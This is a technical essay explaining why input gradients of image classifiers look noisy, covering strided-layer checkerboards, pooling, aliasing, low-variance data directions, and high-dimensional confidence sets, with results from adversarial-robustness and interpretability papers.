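Suppose the network has two of these layers in a row, again with all weights equal to 1. The backward pass goes through the deeper layer first and gives the earlier layer's outputs the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1. Pixels at even positions then receive 2 + 1 = 3, while those at odd positions alternate between 2 and 1. Each added layer makes the repeating pattern longer.

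| Strided layers | Repeating pattern in one dimension | Largest value ÷ smallest, one dimension | Largest value ÷ smallest, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 5 | 25 |

With five layers, the ratio reaches 13 in one dimension and 169 in two. A real network will not match these figures because its weights differ in size and sign. Odena and colleagues say that stacked layers can cancel each other's artifacts but often compound them, creating patterns at several scales.

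Convolutions with a stride of 1 tend to dampen the grid. For example, a stride-1 kernel with two equal weights adds each value to its neighbor and turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into 3, 3, 3, 3. The final image therefore depends on the order of the layers as well as on how many have a stride greater than 1.

### Max pooling and average pooling

A pooling layer summarizes each small window of its input with one number. Average pooling takes the mean, and max pooling takes the largest value. In the backward pass, for a 2 × 2 window and an incoming gradient g, average pooling sends g/4 to each of the four positions. Max pooling sends all of g to the position that had the largest value and nothing to the other three, because a slight change to those three would not affect the output.

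Max pooling scatters the gradient less regularly than a strided convolution does, because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, and the position of that value depends on the image. If pooling windows overlap, one pixel can be the maximum in several of them and receive gradient from each, which makes the gradient more uneven. Odena and colleagues saw both a standard checkerboard and a less organized high-frequency pattern in optimized images, and they believed that max pooling caused the second. They credit Hénaff and Simoncelli's *Geodesics of Learned Representations* (2015) with the earlier link between max pooling and high-frequency artifacts.

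The position that receives the gradient in max pooling can also change abruptly. If the two largest values in a window are 0.50 and 0.51, adding 0.02 to the first moves the whole gradient to that value's position, although the output rises by only 0.01.

GoogLeNet's strided max pooling puts a lot of noise and checkerboard patterns into the gradient. To find which parts of an image contributed to a decision, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) divides the gradient among the positions in each pooling window in proportion to their activations. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares would be 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, instead of the whole gradient going to the first position. The paper cancels the checkerboard patterns separately. The result is smoother and easier to read, but it is no longer the true derivative of the network.

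### Measurements in trained and untrained networks

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much high-frequency content these layers add. They were studying saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a network's decision about a photograph. Many of these maps come directly from the input gradient and look noisy.

To measure the fine detail in gradient maps, they took the Fourier transform of each map, averaged the strength of each spatial frequency over all directions and over 1,000 images, and fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. The steeper the line's downward slope, the less fine detail the maps contain.

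Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backward through ResNet50 and found that the slope jumped toward zero at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers but stayed roughly constant within each block. A ResNet50 with random weights showed a similar trend, so the jumps do not depend on what the network has learned. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, the slope stayed much steeper and the visible checkerboard weakened.

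Each jump coincides with a change in the size of the gradient map, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes from maps of different sizes are not directly comparable. Comparing the two versions of the network at the same layer therefore gives better evidence. However, according to the appendix, the average-pooling version also replaced the strided convolutions, so the experiment shows the joint effect of max pooling and strides in ResNet50, not of max pooling alone.

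VGG16, an older classifier, gives a cleaner comparison because it shrinks its maps only through max pooling. Max pooling again increased the high frequencies in the gradient, while the convolutions between pooling layers smoothed it. Average pooling produced less high-frequency content than the convolutions. The untrained VGG16 had slightly more high-frequency content than the trained one, which suggests that training did not create the pattern and may have slightly reduced it.

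Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of the max-pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1, which keeps the map at almost full size, reduced the high-frequency content. Raising the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference.

### Does the network respond to the high frequencies?

The same paper tested whether the high frequencies in the gradient tell us anything about the network's behavior. For a small change ε to the image x, the network's output f should be approximately

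f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x)

Muzellec and colleagues progressively removed high frequencies from ∇f(x) and measured how far this prediction moved from the true output. Even heavily filtered gradients gave errors close to those of the full gradient, while replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy gave much larger errors. Results were similar for a vision transformer and for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. On these two networks, the researchers also tried a blurry spot at a random position, which is smooth but uninformative. Its error was at least twice that of the most heavily filtered gradient, so smoothness alone does not explain the result.

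They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise. Filtering them out also improved many saliency maps. One test scores a map by how quickly the class probability falls when the pixels it ranks as most important are removed, and how quickly it rises when they are added to a plain image. On this test, filtering raised the score of ResNet50's basic gradient map from 0.18 to 0.28.

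High frequencies can still have a large effect during activation maximization. The term ε·∇f(x) sums contributions from every frequency, and a high-frequency component of the gradient contributes only if ε contains a matching pattern. In a random change, these contributions mostly cancel, as in the linear example of the previous section. Gradient ascent sets ε to η∇f(x), so every component matches. The high-frequency part of the gradient, ∇_high, raises the activation by about η‖∇_high‖², even if it has little effect under most other changes. Filtering the gradient at each step would be a form of preconditioning.

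### From the gradient to the image

Because the grid stays in the same place relative to the pixels, each step of gradient ascent changes the same pixels more than the others, and the pattern accumulates. Odena and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepDream, a 2015 program that changes an image to amplify whatever features a network finds in it. Applying the network at a fixed position produced severe artifacts, and changing the position at each step reduced them.

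The one-dimensional example shows why shifting helps. Moving the image by one pixel turns the pattern 2, 1, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 1, 2, and the two add up to 3, 3, 3, 3. After three strided layers, the pattern repeats every eight pixels, so canceling it completely takes eight positions. *Feature Visualization* uses random shifts. Shifting does not cancel a pattern that raises the activation equally well at every position, so its success is some evidence that part of the noise depends on position. Odena and colleagues presented the comparison as example pictures and did not measure the remaining noise.

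They also tested the gradient's effect on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained using the discriminator's gradient. With a generator that had no built-in tendency to make or avoid checkerboards, a discriminator with stride 2 in its first layer led to strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels, while one with an ordinary convolution in that layer led to very mild artifacts. A grid in the gradient can therefore end up in images made by a trained generator, not only in images made by changing pixels directly.

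The 2023 paper by Herdt and colleagues gives evidence from a method closer to activation maximization. Without regularization, they adjusted an image by gradient descent until an internal layer responded as it did to a real photograph. They compared an untrained ResNet34 with a version that shrinks its maps by bilinear downsampling, which blends neighboring values instead of skipping some of them. They attribute the noise in the standard network's reconstruction to its strided convolutions.

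They also inverted a trained ResNet50 and used other networks to evaluate the results. For photographs of animal faces, they compared reconstructions from unregularized gradient descent with those from StyleGAN2, an image generator. The scores below measure how closely the evaluation network's responses to each reconstruction matched its responses to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. All scores are for the first of the four layers they inverted.

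| Judging network | Unregularized gradient descent | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, with strided convolutions | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| VGG19, with max pooling | 0.722 | 0.801 |

Gradient descent did better only when the judge downsampled its maps in the same way as the inverted network. The two judges also differ in other ways, so downsampling may not explain the whole reversal. Still, noise might transfer between networks partly because they share a grid, even if they share no useful non-robust feature. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring features from transfer.

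### Removing the grid

Smoother downsampling would remove all of the noise if strides and pooling were its only cause. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, eliminated the grid from strided convolutions by inserting a fixed layer before each one. This layer adds up every 2 × 2 block of neighboring values, so on the backward pass each pixel receives the sum of four neighboring gradients. In the earlier example, any 2 × 2 block contains the values 4, 2, 2 and 1, so every pixel receives 9.

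They tested this by sending a constant gradient backward through a layer of a small network. The grid appeared without the smoothing layer and vanished with it. Smoothing also made the classifiers more accurate. On CIFAR10, without the altered copies of training images that most researchers add, test accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. So these networks did not need the grid to classify well. But a test with a constant gradient reveals only the grid, and doesn't show whether an image made by gradient ascent would become recognizable with smoothing.

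In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove the grid from already trained networks. They left the first strided convolution unchanged in all three because they were interested in saliency maps for the hidden layers.

- The surrogate method replaces each remaining strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and bilinear downsampling between them. The new layers learn to reproduce the output of the old one, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
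- The backward method leaves the network's predictions alone. It shifts the gradient by zero or one pixel in each direction and averages the four results.
- The forward method runs each strided convolution on four shifted inputs and averages the outputs, which changes the predictions as well as the gradient.

The surrogate networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. The forward method was less reliable and cut ResNet34's accuracy from 73.29% to 53.25%.

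The checkerboard disappeared in the example maps, but the measured change was smaller. Herdt and colleagues adjusted for the overall strength of each map, then measured its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring values. The reductions below are for maps of the plain gradient, averaged over layers.

| Network | Surrogate | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
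| ResNet50 | 8.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 14.1% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| ResNet18, trained to detect tumors | 16.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% |

Between 71% and 92% of the total variation therefore remained. Some of this variation comes from the edges of real objects rather than noise, but much fine variation also remained even though averaging four shifted copies cancels any pattern that repeats every two pixels.

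The adversarially trained ResNet50 lost at least as much total variation as the standard ResNet50 under every method, which indicates that its gradient also contains a grid. Yet adversarially trained networks often produce recognizable images without constraints on the pixels, so a grid in the gradient is evidently not enough to turn the image into meaningless noise.

Removing the grid made the saliency maps perform worse on a deletion test. When Herdt and colleagues deleted pixels in the order that a map ranked them, the class score fell more slowly with maps from the surrogate networks than with maps from the original networks. For maps made with DeepLift, a method related to the gradient, the surrogate networks scored 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks rely on some pixels more than others because of their strides, which a smoother map would hide.

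ReLU units can also make the gradient noisy, because a small change to the image can switch many of them on or off and abruptly alter the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to average the gradient over several slightly noisy copies of an image. It also says researchers are still unsure whether noise in gradient maps reflects features the network has learned or only the limits of the method.

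### Aliasing and adversarial vulnerability

Odena and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, because small changes to the most influential pixels could have outsized effects.

Whether this unevenness matters should depend on how the attack is limited. Suppose one network has the gradient pattern 4, 2, 2, 1 in each block of four pixels, and another spreads the same total evenly, giving 2.25 to each pixel. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the effect depends on the sum of the gradients, which is equal for the two networks. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the whole change, the effect depends on the length of the gradient. For each block, this is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5 for the uneven pattern and √(4 × 2.25²) = 4.5 for the even one, so the uneven network is 11% more sensitive. In the 1 × 1 case,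 where one pixel in four receives the whole gradient, it would be twice as sensitive as the even network.

Later researchers have focused on aliasing, a related effect in the forward pass. It occurs when a network samples a pattern too coarsely to represent it, so that fine detail looks like coarse structure. If a row of pixels changes by +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and a layer keeps every second value, the result is +1, +1, +1, which turns a nearly invisible texture into a uniform change in brightness. Blurring the row before sampling would average the changes to roughly zero.

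Training alone does not remove this problem. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) showed that an image classifier had the capacity to filter out such patterns before downsampling, but aliasing still occurred in its intermediate layers.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) tested the link to adversarial examples most directly, in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*. They added blurring around strides and pooling, and modified the ReLU units, which can create new high frequencies. They then attacked the networks with 20 gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most ε. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50 on CIFAR10.

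| Network | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| Anti-aliased | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% |

Anti-aliasing helped a lot against the weakest attack but little against the strongest. It worked somewhat better when the limit applied to the L2 norm, with 14.43% accuracy at ε = 8. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 66.61% to 48.53%, and accuracy under the strongest per-pixel attack was still only 0.34%. Because the method changes the ReLU units as well as the downsampling, even the improvement at ε = 2 may not come entirely from changes to strides and pooling.

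Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also looked at the perturbations and found that those for standard networks did not resemble the photograph in edges, color or texture. Anti-aliasing made the edges more recognizable, but not the color or texture. Adversarial training made edges and texture much clearer, and color slightly clearer. Smoother downsampling therefore removes more than a visible grid, but far less noise than adversarial training does.

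A more selective change to the architecture had a smaller effect. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) replaced ordinary downsampling with a method that removes high frequencies in the Fourier transform before shrinking the map, and smooths the cutoff to prevent ripples around edges. This reduced measured aliasing to zero. Under a weak attack, which left the original networks about 69% to 76% accurate on CIFAR10, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points for ResNet-18 and by 1.9 and 2.7 points for two other networks, but fell by 0.8 points for a fourth. Some of these differences are within the variation between training runs, so eliminating aliasing from downsampling gives at most a modest defense on its own.

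Aliasing may still matter during adversarial training. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes suddenly lose all resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that this collapse coincides with an increase in aliasing, but this does not show which causes the other. None of these experiments compared images made by unconstrained activation maximization in trained networks with and without smooth downsampling, which would be the most direct test.

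### Patch grids in vision transformers

Vision transformers usually have no pooling layers, but they begin by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and multiplying each patch by the same weights. This is equivalent to a convolution with a kernel size and stride of 16. Every pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so there is no uneven overlap. However, the weights vary by position within a patch and repeat from patch to patch, so the gradient can contain a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels.

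*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a source of aliasing distinct from downsampling in convolutional networks. Its method, which resembles the shifts in DeepDream, moves the image relative to the patches, runs the unchanged network at several positions, then realigns and combines the predictions.

A transformer's outputs can also contain grids that don't come from the gradient at the pixels. *ElasticDino* (2026) describes position-dependent artifacts in the internal maps of vision transformers, which are most prominent where the image has almost constant color. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces the square blocks in one kind of saliency map to its last step, which enlarges a 7 × 7 map by a factor of 32 to fit the image. The blocks appeared in networks that divide the image differently, so the way the image is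 divided could not be the cause.

Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient helped vision transformers less than it helped convolutional networks. They attribute this to transformers' smoother gradients and lack of max pooling and strides, although cutting an image into patches is itself a strided operation. They also suggest that transformers may involve a different mechanism.

Vision transformers still need constraints even without pooling. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that Gaussian smoothing improves activation maximization in these networks, and CLIP's vision transformer also produces noise images. In its experiments, even smoothing did not yield interpretable images for the keys, queries and values, the internal vectors that control how patches exchange information. Images for the features of the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately,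 were easier to interpret. The image for one feature resembled gravel, and the photographs that most activated another feature showed shopping carts. The feed-forward layers receive the image through the same patch grid as the keys, queries and values, so the grid alone cannot explain the difference.

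## Why does the gradient point away from natural images?

Removing the checkerboard pattern leaves most of the fine variation in the gradient, so part of the noise must have another source. The training data may be one. Photographs vary in only a small fraction of the directions in pixel space, and training on them may barely constrain a network's response in the other directions, which the input gradient also includes.

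### A linear unit trained on images in a subspace

Take the linear unit again, with activation w·x, and train it by gradient descent. For each training image x_j, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is the image itself multiplied by a number L′_j, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation. One training step is therefore

w ← w − η Σ_j L′_j x_j

Every change to the weights is a weighted sum of training images. Suppose that all the images lie in a subspace P, a flat region through the origin with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Then every change to the weights also lies in P. If we split the weights into a part w_P inside P and a part w_⊥ at right angles to it, training changes only w_P. w_⊥ keeps its random starting values unless weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes it.

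The training loss and test accuracy don't depend on w_⊥, because w_⊥·x = 0 for every image in P. But w_⊥ is still part of the input gradient, so gradient ascent adds it to the image at every step.

Suppose the data occupy a 20-dimensional subspace of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 × 224 color image, and each weight starts as a random number with variance 1/150,528, so that w has a length of about 1. Before training, about 20/150,528 of the squared length of w, or 0.013%, lies in the subspace. Training then lengthens w_P, the part of w in the subspace, but a small increase may be enough. An image whose color values have a typical size of 1 has a length of √150,528 ≈ 388. If w_P points in the same direction as the image, a length of 10/388 ≈ 0.026 produces an activation of 10. In that case, 99.93% of the squared length of the gradient still lies outside the subspace.

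The rise in activation is proportional to this squared length, so 99.93% of it also comes from outside the subspace. The share is smaller if the unit has to tell similar images apart. When the relevant difference between two classes is only a tenth as long as the images, w_P must be ten times longer, and the share falls to 93.8%. The parts inside and outside the subspace are equal only when w_P has a length of about 1.

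An image made this way, starting from black, looks like television static because the values of w_⊥ at different pixels are almost independent. In the first case, the image also contains the learned pattern, but it is about 39 times weaker than the static. Blurring the image would help reveal the pattern if the pattern were smooth.

### The same result in a network with a hidden layer

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this argument to the network

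N(x) = Σ_i u_i σ(w_i·x)

where σ is the ReLU function and the sum runs over m hidden units. They trained the weights w_i and fixed each u_i at 1/√m or −1/√m. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_i is again a number times a training image, so the part of each w_i outside the data subspace never changes.

Let d be the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number of dimensions outside the subspace, and k the number of hidden units that are active for an image x in the subspace. Melamed and colleagues proved that the part of the input gradient outside the subspace satisfies

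‖∇_⊥N(x)‖ ≥ √(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. The bound depends on the share of units that are active, k/m, and the share of directions that the data leave empty, ℓ/d. With 20 data dimensions out of 150,528 and half of the units active, it is about 0.5. If the network's output for an image is 5, a slope of 0.5 would bring the output to zero after a change of length 10, less than 3% of the image's length of 388.

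This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the image changes, which a large gradient does not guarantee. A second theorem shows, without this assumption, that a change outside the subspace can reverse the network's answer. The direction of this change is the same for every image, and only the required size varies. The direction is a signed sum of the leftover random parts of all the weight vectors, so for a network like this one the change would look like static.

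The second theorem describes real networks less well. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which in the 150,528-dimensional example allows only about 200 hidden units. Its upper limit on the size of the change is also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and have the sign the proof needs, the limit is about 45 times the network's output. For an output of 5, that is 226, more than half the length of the image. The theorem is informative mainly for large d, because the length of the image grows with d while the limit does not.

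Melamed and colleagues also tested a prediction of the theory. If leftover starting weights cause the weakness, smaller starting weights should make a network harder to fool outside the data subspace and make little difference inside it. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the change that an attacker needed, both outside the subspace and without any restriction. They had almost no effect on attacks inside the subspace.

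Their theorems do not cover convolutional networks or curved data manifolds. A low-dimensional manifold can curve through every direction in pixel space, so that no direction is absent from the training images. Convolution also makes an absent direction less likely. A first-layer filter of 7 × 7 pixels in three colors has 147 weights and receives small patches from all over the image, and patches of photographs vary at least slightly in all 147 directions.

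Two networks with different random starting weights have unrelated leftover weights, so a perturbation made only of one network's leftovers should not fool the other. Yet Szegedy and colleagues, and later Ilyas and colleagues, found perturbations that transfer between networks. Leftover weights can therefore explain only the part of the noise that is specific to one network, such as the perturbations Nakkiran constructed to fool a single network.

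### Directions with little variance

Real photographs have very small but nonzero variance in most directions. Melamed and colleagues applied PCA to CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions. The first 98 directions accounted for 90% of the variance and the first 216 for 95%. The remaining 2,856 directions accounted for the last 5%, so on average each had about 1/500 of the variance of one of the first 98.

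Gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the data varies little. For a linear unit trained to minimize squared error, the distance between a weight and its best value shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the data in that direction. Suppose ηλ is 0.1 for a high-variance direction and one-millionth of that for a low-variance one. After 1,000 steps, the weight along the high-variance direction is essentially at its best value, while the weight along the low-variance direction has moved only 0.01% of the way there from its random starting value.

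Training a classifier for accuracy does little to stop its gradient from pointing away from natural images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) compared datasets by intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the data. The number of training examples a classifier needed correlated closely with that dimension, while the number of pixels had little effect on how well the classifier generalized. A classifier can evidently perform well without learning a sensible response to most of pixel space.

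*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) showed that directions of low variance can also dominate the gradient without any leftover starting weights. Tanay and Griffin first objected to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, arguing that the ordinary activation w·x also grows with the size of the image, so the relative effect of an aligned perturbation need not change. To check this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s. The perturbation that fooled it on 99% of the digits grew roughly in proportion to the images and looked equally strong at both sizes.

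They also built a task in which a linear classifier has a readable gradient. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. Following its gradient from a black-sided image turns the right half gray and then white, as a person would to change the image's class. Linearity and 10,000 input dimensions are therefore not enough to produce noise, even together.

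Tanay and Griffin argue that the direction of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one class to the other, makes the difference. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) points out that the loss gradient is generally perpendicular to this boundary. In the linear case, the weights are perpendicular to it everywhere. Let z be a direction in which the data hardly vary, and v a direction in which they vary a lot. A classifier with the weights

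c = cos(θ)v + sin(θ)z

has a gradient along v when θ is 0° and almost along z when θ is close to 90°. Increasing θ tilts the boundary. If the data have no variance along z, tilting does not change the classification of any image, as long as θ stays below 90° and the offset of the boundary is adjusted.

When the data vary little along z, tilting the boundary changes few classifications. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 along v and one-millionth along z. Tilting the boundary from θ = 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but the share of the gradient's squared length along z, sin²(θ), rises from 2.4% to 97.6%.

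A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to separate two classes by as wide a gap as possible, tilted far more under weak regularization than under strong. It was trained on images of 3s and 7s, and its tilt was the angle between its weights and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With the strongest regularization, the angle was about 4° and the weights looked like that difference. With weak regularization, the angle rose to about 83°, and the weights looked like random noise and relied mostly on directions in which the images vary little.

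A moderate tilt gave the best test accuracy, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of faint but useful patterns. The weights became noisy later, when the SVM began to fit chance details of the training images. Even then, the weights had no component along directions in which the digits did not vary at all, because an SVM's weights are a weighted sum of training images with no random starting part.

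The choice of pixel scale matters too. When Tanay and Griffin whitened the digits before training an SVM, giving all directions equal variance, even a well-regularized SVM put most of its weight on directions that had originally contained almost no variance, some of it from rounding errors alone. The classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet a change of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting causes a nonlinear form of this tilting in deep networks, which then produces adversarial noise. Their experiments support this only for linear classifiers. If overfitting were the main cause in deep networks, more training data should make the networks harder to fool, but the next set of experiments showed little sign of that.

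### Attacks on and off the natural-image manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. This is hard to measure with photographs because nobody knows exactly where the manifold lies. They generated their own images instead, by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. The manifold of these images is known by construction, so a program can search for the point on it nearest to any given image.

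In one study, researchers attacked small convolutional networks with the gradient-based method of Mądry and colleagues, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For almost every adversarial example, the nearest point on the manifold of letter images was the original letter. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the same as the size of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. The researchers found the same on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST that includes handwritten letters, where they approximated the manifold around each image with its 50 nearest neighbors.

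A random direction would also be almost perpendicular to the manifold, so a right angle does not show that the gradient avoids it. In a 784-dimensional space, a 50-dimensional subspace contains on average 6.4% of the squared length of a random vector, so the part of a random change perpendicular to the subspace is about 97% as long as the whole change. The experiments show that the gradient is not strongly biased toward the few directions in which real letters vary, so it points almost entirely away from them.

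Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They used a decoder G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and searched over z instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for this search is

∇_z a(G(z)) = Jᵀ∇_x a(x)

where a is the quantity to maximize, x = G(z), and J contains the derivative of each pixel with respect to each number in z. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards every part of the input gradient that the decoder cannot produce by a small change to z.

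For the artificial letters, the decoder was exact. For EMNIST, small pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a changed image would normally keep its true class. Adversarial examples on the manifold existed for all the datasets, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones and generally changed the image more. Most of the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The face images were less convincing because the decoders did not reproduce faces well.

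Adversarial examples can lie on or off the manifold of natural images. The existence of both kinds shows that an ordinary network's gradient has a part that people can interpret and a much larger part that they cannot. Searching through a decoder isolates the interpretable part, although the decoder also determines which changes are possible.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, error on ordinary test images fell and attacks on the manifold succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The average perturbation size on the face photographs supported the same conclusion. A network trained on more images from the manifold learns more about the manifold, but apparently very little about the space around it. At least for these small images and networks, this fits the idea of unconstrained directions better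 than the idea that noise comes mainly from overfitting.

### How much of pixel space gets a confident answer?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approached the same problem from the other side. Instead of perturbing natural images, they asked which images of any kind a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For a class c, they studied the set

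{x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c|x) > 0.9}

where D is the number of color values in the image and p(c|x) is the probability the network gives to the class. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for that class. "High-confidence set" is a plainer name and avoids confusion with the natural-image manifold.

To draw samples from this set, they started with an image whose color values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly took a step of gradient ascent on log p(c|x) and clipped the values to between 0 and 1, until the probability exceeded the threshold. This is activation maximization of a class probability with an early stop and no constraint except the range of pixel values.

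They measured the dimension of a collection of samples in two ways. The main measure is the participation ratio

d_PR = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

in which λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in all D directions, the result is D. If one direction has variance 100 and another hundred directions have variance 1, it is 200²/10,100, or about 4, so directions with little variance barely count.

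The second measure, called two nearest neighbors, uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbor. In a high-dimensional set, these two distances tend to be almost equal. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their results for networks as lower limits.

| Network | Color values per image | Participation ratio, high-confidence images | Participation ratio, natural images | Nearest-neighbor dimension, high-confidence images | Nearest-neighbor dimension, natural images |
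|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The first two networks are standard classifiers, with accuracies of 94.78% and 76.52% on ordinary test images and 0% under attack. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8. CLIP gives a similarity score instead of a class probability, so they required a score of at least 0.6. A natural image paired with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat" typically scores about 0.3, and random static scores about 0.25. The CLIP samples looked like noise even though they scored about twice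 as high as a real photograph.

As a control, the procedure was repeated for the full-size CLIP images with a meaningless string of letters in place of the caption. The dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples again looked like noise. The measured dimension therefore does not depend on the meaning of the target. That could be because CLIP assigns high scores to a vast range of images for any caption, or because the sampling method produces high-dimensional collections whatever the target is.

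### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with nearly as many dimensions as pixel space must pass close to every image, and that this is why small perturbations can always reach it. They illustrated the argument with a filled ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to its surface is approximately

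(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The number 6 comes from the starting images. A random value between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, and the difference between two such values has variance 1/6. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own dimensions when the random image lies beyond its edge.

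For CIFAR10, two random images are a squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512 apart on average. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance was about 500 to a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 to a full-dimensional one. The formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. It predicts the general fall in distance better than it predicts the exact distance at high dimensions.

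The distance also depends on R, so a high-dimensional set is not necessarily close to every point. Dimension does not determine volume either. Images whose color values all lie between 0.25 and 0.75 form a cube with the full 3,072 dimensions, but it occupies only 1/2^3,072 of the space of possible images. Salvatore and colleagues infer from the dimensions that networks confidently misclassify exponentially more images than people do. This may be true, but they did not measure volume.

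Researchers recorded how far gradient ascent moved an image of random static before each network reached the confidence threshold. This distance is an upper limit on how far the static is from the nearest image that meets the threshold, since a shorter route might exist. For networks with the highest measured dimensions, the squared distance was close to zero. Gradient ascent can therefore produce a confident answer while barely changing the static.

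### How much of the measured dimension comes from the starting images?

If the ascent hardly moves the image, the samples inherit nearly all of their variety from the random starts. A million different static images would have a very high participation ratio even if no network were involved. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximation that makes it possible to calculate how high. For P samples of Q variables, the measured value is roughly

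1/d_PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

where γ is the value for unlimited samples and variables. For independent static, γ has no upper limit and the last term vanishes. With a million samples, which is the number Salvatore and colleagues used in their checks on sample size, pure static would score about 3,063 for CIFAR10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. These are almost the same as the values they report for the two standard classifiers. CLIP's figure for full-size images is about 3% higher. Its result for small images, 2,650, is clearly below the value for static, so there the ascent had changed the starting images noticeably.

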